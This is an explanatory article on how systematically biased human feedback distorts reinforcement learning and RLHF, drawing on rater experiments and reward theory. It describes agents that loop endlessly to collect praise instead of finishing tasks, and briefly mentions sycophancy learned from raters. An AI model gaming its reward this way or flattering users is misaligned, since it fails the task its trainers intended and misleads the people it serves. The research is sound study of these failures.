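# Effects of systematically biased human feedback on reinforcement learning

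## How human judgements become reward, and what makes an error systematic

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program (the agent, or learner) acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that score well. Usually a designer writes the scoring rule in advance, but for many tasks nobody can write one, because it is hard to say in code what makes a scrambled egg well cooked or an answer helpful. A person can instead supply the scores by rating what the program does or choosing between two attempts. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the practice back to work in the early 2000s in which programs learned directly from human rewards. It later became a standard stage in training chatbots.

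Some errors in human scoring are random. Others are systematic, meaning they push scores in the same direction each time, as when a rater keeps favouring the answer that sounds more confident. The effect of a systematic error on the learner depends on how the training method uses the scores.

### The vocabulary, on one small task

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog stands on a grid and has to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step the worker moved a slider between punishments such as scolding and rewards such as treats. Before any human marks come in, suppose that a designer scores the dog: 10 points for reaching yellow, minus 10 for each green square, nothing for any other step. (These point values are invented for illustration.)

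The dog's *policy* is its rule for choosing a step on each square, usually a set of probabilities. The number it receives after a step is the *reward*. One walk from the start to the yellow square is an *episode*, after which the dog goes back to the start and the count begins afresh. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

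return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a clean route of four steps returns 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, and one of six steps returns 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. The shorter route is better only because of discounting. At γ = 1, both routes return 10, so the dog gains nothing by hurrying. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so every clean first step scores the same.

If the dog takes each of the two clean routes half the time, its average return from the start is 6.60. This average is the *value* of the starting square under this policy. The *advantage* of an action is the return it leads to minus that value, which is +0.69 for setting off on the short route and −0.69 for the long one. Advantages change with the policy, even though the grid and the points stay fixed. Once the dog always takes the short route, the short route's advantage falls to zero and the long route's to −1.39. For a dog that has so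 far walked straight through the green and earned a negative return, the long route has an advantage above 5.9.

A learner has to estimate these values from experience. In many algorithms a component called the *critic* does this, and after each step the algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's forecast:

error = reward + γ × value of the new square − value of the old square

If the dog takes the first step of the short route, it earns no reward yet but reaches a square worth 8.1, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 6.60 = 0.69. This is again the advantage, and the algorithm makes the step more likely in proportion to it. The critic learns its values from the same rewards, so a skew in them affects the error immediately through the reward and later through the critic's forecasts.

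### Three ways of using a person's marks

The most direct method treats the marks as the reward and maximises their return. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied this method in six experiments. They separate the learning objective, which is the return in human marks, from the task objective, which is what the trainer wants done. The two can conflict. For example, if a trainer rewards a robot for every step towards her, a robot that maximises the sum of these rewards may do better by never reaching her. Designers had mostly avoided this problem, perhaps without noticing it, by discounting future rewards heavily. Knox and Stone found discount factors as low as 0.7 in earlier work on human reward, whereas values below 0.9 are rare for rewards written in code. Their own earlier method, TAMER, sets the discount factor γ to zero. The learner then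 ignores future marks, so the trainer has to account for all of an action's good and bad consequences in a single mark.

A second method treats a mark as a comment on the learner's current behaviour. Ho and Austerweil (2015) ran two experiments with a virtual animal-training task and found that people's feedback fitted this reading better than it fitted a reward to be maximised. MacGlashan and colleagues went further and argued that people's marks resemble advantages. Their workers marked the same mediocre step up after seeing the dog behave badly and down after seeing it behave well. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore has no critic and uses the human mark in place of the critic's error. It changes the policy by a learning rate times the mark times the direction that makes the action more likely.

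Whether some patterns of feedback count as errors depends on the method the designer picks. For example, a trainer may stop praising a dog once it has learned the route, so the same behaviour earns less praise than before. This *policy-dependent feedback* is damaging if the learner treats feedback as reward, because good behaviour seems to have become worse. The same feedback is correct for a learner that treats it as advantages, since the absence of praise then means there is nothing left to improve.

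The third method, and the one behind chatbots, is reinforcement learning from human feedback in the narrow sense, or *RLHF*. Here people's judgements serve as data for a *reward model*, a second program that predicts what score a person would give, and the policy trains against those predictions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari video games, and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a reward r to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into choice probabilities:

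probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When two behaviours have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%. Fitting means adjusting r until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. On the simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the learner close to one trained on the real reward. People judged less than 1% of what the learner did. This saves human effort, but the reward model extends their judgements, along with any bias in them, to a large amount of behaviour that no one looked at.

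*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for language models: train a model to follow users' requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. A penalty usually keeps the optimised model close to the one it started from. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers train on the result of that check instead. They use human preferences mostly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

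### Noise and bias in numbers

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions. Action A turns out well 80% of the time and action B 60%, so their true values are 0.8 and 0.6. Raters label each outcome good or bad, and the learner averages the labels.

Suppose 20% of labels flip at random. A's average falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and B's falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The flips move both averages closer to 0.5 and shrink the gap from 0.20 to 0.12, but A stays ahead, as it would at any flip rate below one half. If instead no labels flip but raters add 0.3 to B's score because B looks confident, B scores 0.9 and overtakes A, which stays at 0.8.

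More labels help in the first case and hurt in the second. The figures below are approximate chances that A, the better action, comes out ahead:

| Labels per action | 20% random flips | 0.3 added to B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 81% | 16% |
| 100 | 96% | 2% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

More labels from biased raters make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. When there are few labels, random variation sometimes leads it to the correct answer despite the bias, but this never happens when there are many.

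*Random noise* is error that depends on nothing about the behaviour except its true quality. This includes the mistakes raters make more often when two attempts are nearly equal, since those mistakes favour neither attempt for any reason apart from its quality. *Systematic bias* is error that depends on other features of the behaviour, or on the rater or the context, so collecting more feedback does not average it away. Learning can still work despite a good deal of noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 comparison labels, and the reward models still improved along the same curve as with clean labels, though with a slightly looser fit.

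Having many raters does not protect against bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) examines the case where stress shifts raters' preferences. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose preferences shift by δ, the pooled preference shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, which would become a lead of about 0.12 points in a reward model. Raters who share working conditions may also make the same errors. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation increases the uncertainty but does not change the average bias. All these inputs are illustrative, as the paper proposes a hypothesis about stressed raters and does not measure them.

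Some systematic errors are harmless. If the raters had added 0.1 to B, or 0.3 to both actions, A would still have won. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) similarly found that shifting the whole rating scale left a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 with clean labels, whereas randomising half the labels cut it to 0.757. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) seems to show the opposite, as its model, which combined several automated judges, held up reasonably under random noise but did worse when raters consistently scored too high or too low. The different measures probably explain much of the disagreement. The benchmark tests only which of two answers ranks higher, which a uniform shift cannot change, while the multi-judge study measured how well the model predicted the scores themselves.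 In reinforcement learning, a constant bonus doesn't affect a single choice, but over several steps a longer sequence of actions collects more of it.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, complain that most methods nevertheless treat people as noisy but unbiased. Real ratings contain both noise and bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which looks like pure noise. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. An average over all raters includes some of this leniency. The dataset has no true harm scores, so we can't tell from it which half was more accurate.

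### The main kinds of skew

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts the biases into four types, which are distribution (people give more positive than negative marks), context, complexity and time. The four groups in the table below loosely follow that list and include only biases that researchers have tied to reinforcement learning.

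A rater's marks can depend on earlier performance. In the contrast effect, for example, a fair performance looks worse after a good one. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested for this effect by asking online workers to rate programs that were playing Atari games. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that replaces the human rater with a program, simulates recency weighting. Its "myopic" teacher reduces the weight of a move by a factor of 0.9 for each step back from the end of a clip, so a move twenty steps before the end counts for about an eighth as much as the last one. Another teacher gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time. Both teachers remain in use, for instance in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), although Lindner and El-Assady object that the benchmark is based on neither human data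 nor the psychology of bias. Ratings can also depend on features of the answer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or more emoji-laden answers may win votes over equally informative plain ones. Agreement with the user is another such feature, and models that learn to agree with users show *sycophancy*.

| Skew | What the rater does | Example | Described by |
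|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to past performance | Judges against what came before | The same step earns praise after a bad walk and a scolding after a good one | Ramesh and colleagues; MacGlashan and colleagues |
| Generally positive or harsh | Marks everything up, or everything down | Most steps earn a treat, including pointless ones | Knox and Stone; Metz and colleagues |
| Recency-weighted | Judges mainly by the end | A clumsy walk with a neat finish beats a steady one | Lee and colleagues |
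| Drawn to a feature | Rewards a trait apart from its worth | A long or agreeable answer beats a better short one | *compar:IA* |

### What "performance loss" means

Performance loss is a fall in *true reward*, the score that the designer or trainer would give without error. In the two-action example, the biased raters steer the learner from A to B, and true reward drops from 0.8 to 0.6, a loss of 25%. The raters' average score rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so anyone who saw only their scores would conclude that training had gone well.

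Percentages like this depend on where the scale's zero is. If every true score were one point higher, the loss from the same mistake would be 0.2 out of 1.8, or 11%.

To measure a loss in performance, researchers need the true reward, so they mostly work on tasks that already have one, such as video games with a score. They hide the score from the learner, train it on human or simulated judgements, and then use the score to evaluate it. Lee and colleagues divide this learner's return by the return of a learner trained directly on the true reward. Human feedback was originally wanted for tasks with no reward function, and for those Christiano and colleagues could only show people videos and ask whether the behaviour met the stated goal. Metz and colleagues suggest comparing people's feedback with a reference set of labelled items, but add that a true reward may not exist for matters of taste.

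Simulated raters avoid the difficulty because the experimenter specifies both the true reward and the error, and they can be run thousands of times. But the simulated error is only what the experimenter assumed it to be. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 for learning from preferences had been tested with human raters other than their inventors. The same paper tested its method with eight volunteers and found only a small gap between training on their ratings and training on simulated ones, which is mildly reassuring, though only for one algorithm on two tasks.

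## Experiments on raters: the same behaviour gets different marks

To test whether people's marks are systematically biased, researchers keep the behaviour fixed and change the conditions under which people rate it. For instance, separate groups watch the same clip after different warm-ups, or one person watches the same clip twice. Any consistent difference in the marks must then come from the raters or their circumstances.

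### A middling player after a beginner or an expert

Ramesh and colleagues ran six trials of this kind, each with 150 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Every worker rated two videos from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"), each showing a program playing one complete Atari game. The researchers hid the game score in all but one trial. They were interested in the ratings of the second video, which showed a middling player that reached 40 to 60% of a fully trained program's score. One group first saw a beginner, which reached about 10% of that score, another first saw an expert, and a control group saw only middling players.

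Workers could tell the players apart. In Pong, those who saw the beginner first gave it 1.94 on average, while the middling player got 2.63 and the expert 4.50. But their marks did not follow the game scores very closely. In Breakout, a player with half the expert's score got 4.06, while the expert got 4.50.

Workers gave the middling player higher marks after seeing the beginner and lower marks after seeing the expert, as the contrast effect predicts. This happened in Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, and in each of the six comparisons with the control group, chance alone would produce a shift this large less than once in 100 trials. Based on the test statistics, a randomly chosen worker who saw the beginner first in Pong would give a higher mark than a randomly chosen worker from the control group 66% of the time, counting ties as half. If seeing the beginner made no difference, the figure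 would be 50%.

| Trial | Higher mark than control after a beginner | Lower mark than control after an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 66% | 66% |
| Beam Rider | 67% | 63% |
| Breakout | 69% | 64% |
| Pong, game score visible | 73% | 55% |
| Pong, player from 60% of the way through training | 63% | 64% |
| Pong, player from 80% of the way through training | 56% | 55% |

In the first three rows, this is a moderate shift of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points on the five-point scale, if the ratings followed a bell curve with the same spread as the control group's. By comparison, the gap between beginner and expert in Pong was more than 2.5 points.

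The control group's marks come from the first video each worker saw, but the other groups rated the middling player second. People may mark a second video higher or lower regardless of what came first. This would push both groups' marks in the same direction, so it can't explain why one group's marks rose and the other's fell, but it could make one of the two shifts look larger than it is.

Showing the game score did not remove the effect. Workers who had seen the beginner still marked the middling player up. The drop in marks after seeing the expert was smaller and could be chance (p = 0.07). In a direct comparison of the two groups, a worker who had seen the beginner gave the higher mark 78% of the time.

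The effect faded when workers rated a player from late in training. The main Pong trial used a player from 40% of the way through, and the shift in marks was about as large at 60%. At 80%, an overall test found no reliable difference between the three groups (p = 0.24). Ramesh and colleagues suggest that by then workers could hardly tell this player from the expert. That would explain why comparison with the expert no longer lowered its marks, but not why comparison with the beginner failed to raise them. Perhaps the player was already so good that the scale left little room for higher marks. The researchers leave open whether the effect had disappeared or their scale had failed to detect it.

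Each worker rated two videos in a single sitting, which took about 25 minutes, judging by the pay. Ramesh and colleagues dropped workers who answered questions about the task wrongly, so the published comparisons cover 658 of the 900. They later simulated trainers on the assumption that the same shift builds up as one learner improves over a long training run, but an experiment with two videos per worker cannot show that.

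Contrast effects also occur in other fields. Ramesh and colleagues cite research showing that Olympic judges' scores for one athlete depend on how good the previous athlete was, and that investors are less impressed by a company's earnings if the previous day's announcements were surprisingly good.

### Standards that rise over months

A much larger set of ratings leads to a different conclusion about how quickly people's standards change. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots, and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs of chatbots whose versions had not changed.

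For the same pair of chatbots, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and went from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder questions do not seem to explain the rise, since it was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts.

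Individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and by 2.30 when they judged the same pair again more than a month later, so fussier people joining the site would not fully explain the change. Voters were identified by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote. Given the same pair of answers, a voter who arrived a month later than another was 1.25 points more likely to reject both.

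People's comparisons changed less over time than their absolute judgements. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger chatbot about as often at the end of the period as at the start. When a rater's standard rises, they mark both answers down but still prefer the same one.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the short-term effect that Ramesh and colleagues had found, but did not find it. Voters were no harsher after a vote that involved a strong chatbot, and were slightly milder when the researchers compared each voter only with themselves. The two results may be compatible. In the Atari trials, workers had just seen an expert play the same game. On Arena, the previous vote could be days old or concern another question, and most differences between chatbots are subtler than the difference between a beginner and an expert at Pong. Still, the Arena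 result is a reason to doubt that contrast effects appear wherever people rate one thing after another.

One would expect this slow rise if people judge each chatbot against all the others they have used, but the data do not prove that they do. The average quality of the chatbots on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that changed steadily over those months could be responsible. Voters may also have learned to spot more flaws without raising their standards.

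### The same step from a bad dog and a good one

A person training a program usually watches one learner change rather than comparing different players. MacGlashan and colleagues recreated this situation with the virtual dog on its grid of yellow and green squares. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples.

The dog then made three walks. On the first two, it behaved as described. The bad dog went straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a clean detour, and the good dog took the shortest clean route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. All workers therefore saw the same first step on that walk and differed only in what they had seen and heard about the dog before. The slider's values ran from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

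| The dog until then | Mean mark for the same step | Median mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers' marks varied a lot, with a standard deviation above 20 in every group, but the marks for the formerly bad dog were reliably higher than those in either other group. The difference in marks between the alright dog and the good dog could be due to chance.

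In these results, workers seem to have rewarded improvement and punished the lack of it. A simple contrast effect does not quite fit the numbers, because it would put the lowest marks after the good dog. The idea that people's marks measure an action's advantage does not quite fit either. A dog that always takes the detour is doing exactly as well as usual, so the step's advantage is zero, yet workers gave it −18.3.

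Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on what the rater is trying to do. For the Atari workers it was an error, because they had to say how well a program played, and a middling game is equally good whatever came before it. The dog's trainers had to change its behaviour, and praising a poor attempt because it beats the last one is a sensible way to do that. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers deliberately praise a half-right action at first and punish it once the animal can do better. Trainers also give more praise for bigger improvements. The experiment recorded only the workers' marks, so it doesn't show how many of them had such a plan.

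### Rewards to collect, or signals of right and wrong

If people use marks to teach, they must have some idea of how the learner will respond. They might expect it to collect as many rewards as possible, or to take each reward as a sign that it acted correctly. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task in which these two expectations lead to different marks.

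The virtual dog lives on a grid of nine squares. A path leads up the left side and along the top to a house, and the other squares are garden. In the first experiment, 39 workers had the goal of teaching each dog to enter the house without leaving the path. They saw 24 single steps, each by a different dog, and gave each step a mark between −1 and +1.

Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for each step along the path and −0.3 for each step through the garden (values invented for illustration). A dog could take three steps along the path, earning 1.5, then three steps back to the start through the garden, losing 0.9. Each loop gives it a net gain of 0.6, and it can repeat the loop indefinitely. Such a loop is called a *positive circuit*. A dog that wants treats, and cares enough about future ones, will keep circling and never enter the house, whereas a dog that reads the marks as right and wrong will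 learn the route without trouble.

Of the 39 workers, 36 gave marks that added up to a positive total for this loop, 1.20 on average. About nine in ten thought that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise than nothing at all, so they were not assuming that dogs ignore later treats. Only one worker's marks suited a dog trying to maximise treats.

The experiment counts more strongly against the other account than it does in favour of the signalling account. As the signalling account predicts, 17 workers praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 17 praised any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, which neither account predicts. Most of this second group had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they probably had not misunderstood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to teach "stay on the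 path" first and the rest later.

Whether the feedback was physical or verbal made little difference. In a follow-up reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) gave 40 workers a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and another 40 a scale with only praise and scolding. The marks of 36 workers in the first group and 35 in the second contained a positive circuit.

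### Praise that fades

People often give less feedback as a learner improves. Isbell and colleagues noticed this in 2002 with Cobot, an early program that learned from its users' rewards. According to Ramesh and colleagues, those rewards shrank exponentially as the program's performance improved. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers may be responding to the learner's progress, or may just be getting tired.

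The second experiment by Ho and colleagues in 2015 helps separate these. In it, 37 workers trained a single dog for eight "game days". The dog improved over the first five days and walked the route perfectly on the next two. Praise for correct steps fell from the third day on but stayed above zero. On the last day the dog walked the profitable loop, and 24 of the 37 workers still gave it a positive total.

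Workers also rated the dog's ability after each day, and those ratings closely followed its true skill (correlation 0.93), so they praised the dog less even though they could see it improving. Ho and colleagues think that some workers were weaning the dog off rewards. Tiredness could also explain the decline, because the slider started at "do nothing" and a bored worker might barely have moved it. Tiredness is a less likely explanation for the three-walk experiment, where every group had watched the same number of walks and the marks changed sign instead of just shrinking.

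In 2019 Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with a longer run to see whether praise would disappear. After seven consecutive perfect days, marks for correct steps on the way to the house had fallen by roughly 0.05 a day but were still about 0.4. The average total for the loop had fallen to 0.19, which was indistinguishable from zero. People seem to remove the incentive to go round in circles eventually, but slowly, and only after the learner has mastered the task. A program that maximised its marks would have found a loop with a positive total long before then.

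In nearly all of these experiments, the marks had no effect on the learner. The Atari players were recordings, and the researchers had fixed the dog's moves in advance, although workers believed they were training it. This kept the behaviour identical for everyone, but nobody could see their marks have a bad effect and change them. An exception is the last set of experiments in the 2019 paper, where workers trained real learning programs. Some of these programs maximised the marks, while others treated them as signals. A trainer whose dog kept circling could cut the praise or raise the punishments. Across all the experiments, including these, Ho and colleagues found that people strongly tended to use marks as signals.

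### What the rater expects of the learner

Marks can also depend on what a rater thinks the learner is capable of. Suppose a rater compares two videos of a self-driving car, one on a short road along the edge of a cliff and the other on a longer road inland. Both drives go well. The cliff road is better if the trained car will drive perfectly, but if it will make mistakes, the rater should choose the inland road, even though nothing went wrong on the cliff road in the video.

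In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people reason this way. They showed one group of participants a video of a simulated car obeying the traffic laws and safely overtaking a slower one. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with one faster drive and one more cautious drive.

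Participants who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen the good driving. In about 65% of random pairings of one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes leaned further towards caution. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015), but neither group differed reliably from the people who had seen no video. The study had only 46 people per group after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks and balanced the groups. It also counted only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect could be different among less certain answers.

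Comparisons protected the Arena rankings from rising standards, but they do not protect against raters' distrust of the car, because distrust leads raters to prefer one type of behaviour over another.

The resulting preference for caution is an error only if the distrust is misplaced. Dandekar and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated learner on a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. They varied the share of its moves that were random and the share that simulated raters assumed when comparing its routes. When none of its moves were random, the learner earned an average return of 7.92 with raters who knew this and 3.47 with raters who expected half its moves to be random. When half its moves really were random, it did better with the sceptical raters, at −7.36 against −8.45. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. The exception was a learner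 that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better with raters who assumed that it never would (3.11 against 1.47).

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Most of the experiments so far compare groups of people, but *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared each person's first and second ratings of the same behaviour. Ninety crowd workers rated 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then unknowingly rated the same clips again. Half chose between "good" and "bad", and half gave a number from 0 to 10.

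Workers who chose between "good" and "bad" gave the same answer twice for 76% of the clips. On the 0–10 scale, only 25% of the marks matched exactly, although 78% were within two points of each other. Some of this inconsistency is random noise. But 74 of the 90 workers also shifted their average between the two rounds by more than half a point on the 0–10 scale or five percentage points in the share of "good" ratings. Of these, 48 became more generous.

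The figure of 74 overstates the drift, because someone who changes 24 out of 100 good-or-bad answers at random will shift their average by more than five points about three times in ten. Under a stricter test, 15 of the 45 workers who chose between "good" and "bad" still changed significantly, as did 27 of the 45 who gave numbers. These workers' marks mostly drifted upwards, while Arena voters became harsher, so people don't always get stricter with practice. If workers in the Atari trials also became more generous on their second video, those trials would overstate the rise after a beginner and understate the fall after an expert.

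Differences between raters can hide a change in the learner. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent in regular use. The two-week period a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. With differences this large, an agent can appear to get worse just because a strict reviewer has replaced a lenient one.

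In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, more inconsistent raters tended to find the prompts less harmful overall, with a correlation of −0.65. The researchers measured inconsistency by dividing the variation in each person's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation among randomly chosen scores from the same person.

This affects the labels that a model would learn from. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of the prompts. According to an appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared the majority verdict with that of the full pool. The verdict differed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine both counts,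 in which case removing the inconsistent raters alone would change the verdict for about 11% of prompts.

Raters' scores also changed with a prompt's wording. When two prompts meant the same thing, a rater's scores for them differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time, though this comes from only three pairs of prompts. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

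Age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues checked explained almost none of the differences in raters' consistency, so a developer could not easily avoid inconsistent raters by recruiting different kinds of people. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered ratings, so it remains unknown whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

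## Theory: which distortions of a reward change what is learned

When a learner uses human marks directly as its reward, one can work out mathematically which distortions of those marks can change the best policy, meaning the one with the highest return. Some kinds of distortion never change it, however large they are, while others can do so even when they are small. A distortion that leaves the best policy unchanged may still make it harder to find. Worked examples without a named source are illustrative calculations with invented numbers.

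### Scaling every mark

If a trainer halves every reward, every return halves too, so the policy with the highest return stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, include multiplication by a positive number among the few changes to a reward that leave the best policy unchanged in every task.

Scaling the reward does change the size of each update, because the learner adjusts its policy in proportion to the error. Halving the rewards has much the same effect as halving the learning rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that very large advantages make updates too large and that tiny advantages can make updates vanish.

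Scale also matters if the learner never settles on one action. Many learners keep choosing partly at random, with each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its advantage. If one action is worth 1 point and another 0, such a learner picks the better one 73% of the time. If the trainer halves the points it gives, the learner picks the better action only 62% of the time and earns 15% less true reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that such policies depend on the scale of the reward even though the best policy does not.

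A bigger problem arises when the scale changes during training, such as when a trainer's praise fades. Suppose a good action ends the episode and has always earned 10 points, so the critic predicts 10. The trainer now gives 6 for the same action. No later reward follows, so the error is 6 − 10 = −4, and the algorithm makes the action less likely even though it is as good as before. If the critic moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, the error takes 22 repetitions to shrink to about −0.4.

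An out-of-date critic can reverse the order of two actions. Suppose the learner could instead take a step that earns nothing immediately but leads to a square the critic values at 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, this step was worth 7.2, less than the 10 for the good action. The trainer has since cut all marks by 40%, so the two are now worth 4.3 and 6. But the critic still values the square at 8, which gives the step an error of 7.2 − 10 = −2.8, compared with −4 for the good action. The worse action therefore ranks above the good one until the learner has visited the square often enough for the critic to lower the square's value below 6.7.

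### Adding a constant to every mark

If every episode lasts the same number of steps, a trainer who adds one point to the reward at each step raises every return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. This also holds for a task that never ends, where adding a constant c to each reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, with γ the discount factor. But in many tasks the learner's behaviour determines how long the episode lasts, and then adding a constant can change the best policy completely.

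Take a trainer who gives +1 for every step that looks reasonable, and a learner with a discount factor of 0.99. If the learner keeps walking for ever, its marks total

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

A five-step walk to the goal earns only 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ = 4.9, because the episode then ends. For finishing to pay, the last step would have to earn more than 99 extra points. Punishing some of the wandering may not be enough either. A two-step loop that earns +1 and then −0.5 is still worth

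(1 − 0.5 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25

With a discount factor of 0.9, the same loop is worth 2.9 and the walk to the goal 4.1, so a more short-sighted learner would finish the task. A loop that gave +1 at every step would still be worth more than the walk at any discount factor above zero.

Some bonuses can never create such a loop. Ng and colleagues proved that a designer can give every situation a score Φ, called its *potential*, and safely add this bonus to each move:

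bonus = γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

Suppose Φ measures closeness to the goal and is zero once the episode has ended. The learner then gains points for approaching the goal and loses them for retreating. Along any route, the potential of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. Only the potential of the starting point remains, and it is the same for every route from that point. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of hand-written bonuses to rewards that lacked this form. The dog trainers' praise for any step onto the path, whichever way it led, also lacked it.

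### Positive circuits in user studies

Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). It matters only if people give more praise than punishment, and they usually do. Of 46 people who trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment.

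Knox and Stone then fitted a model to the marks of each of the 19 car trainers and used its predictions as the reward for a new learner. The car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, and each attempt ended after 400 steps if it had not got there. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 learners ended up failing to reach the top in time. With 0.99, 18 did. Many had done well at first. The learners that failed also collected more predicted human reward than those that succeeded, as expected if they were repeating a loop of actions to collect positive marks. A weakness of this test is that the people had trained a learner that considered only the next mark. They might have marked differently if they had seen the car repeat such a loop.

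The next experiment removed this weakness by having 42 online workers train a robot live on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Each robot had one of five discount factors, and training stopped after it reached the goal five times or took 300 steps. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The number of robots that reached the goal all five times differed clearly between discount factors of 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) and between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not between 0 and 0.7. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had the trainers who gave the most praise relative to punishment.

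Trainers tried to adapt. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most of them punished more than they praised, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. The feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers still contained at least one positive circuit, as did the feedback from half of those who mostly punished.

Knox and Stone later found a remedy that did not require trainers to change. When the robot reached the goal, it immediately returned to the start and kept collecting marks, so finishing no longer stopped the praise. In the five-step example above, a learner that keeps walking to the goal now collects 100 points, the same as one that circles forever. One extra point for each arrival raises the total for walking to the goal to about 120, which makes circling the worse choice.

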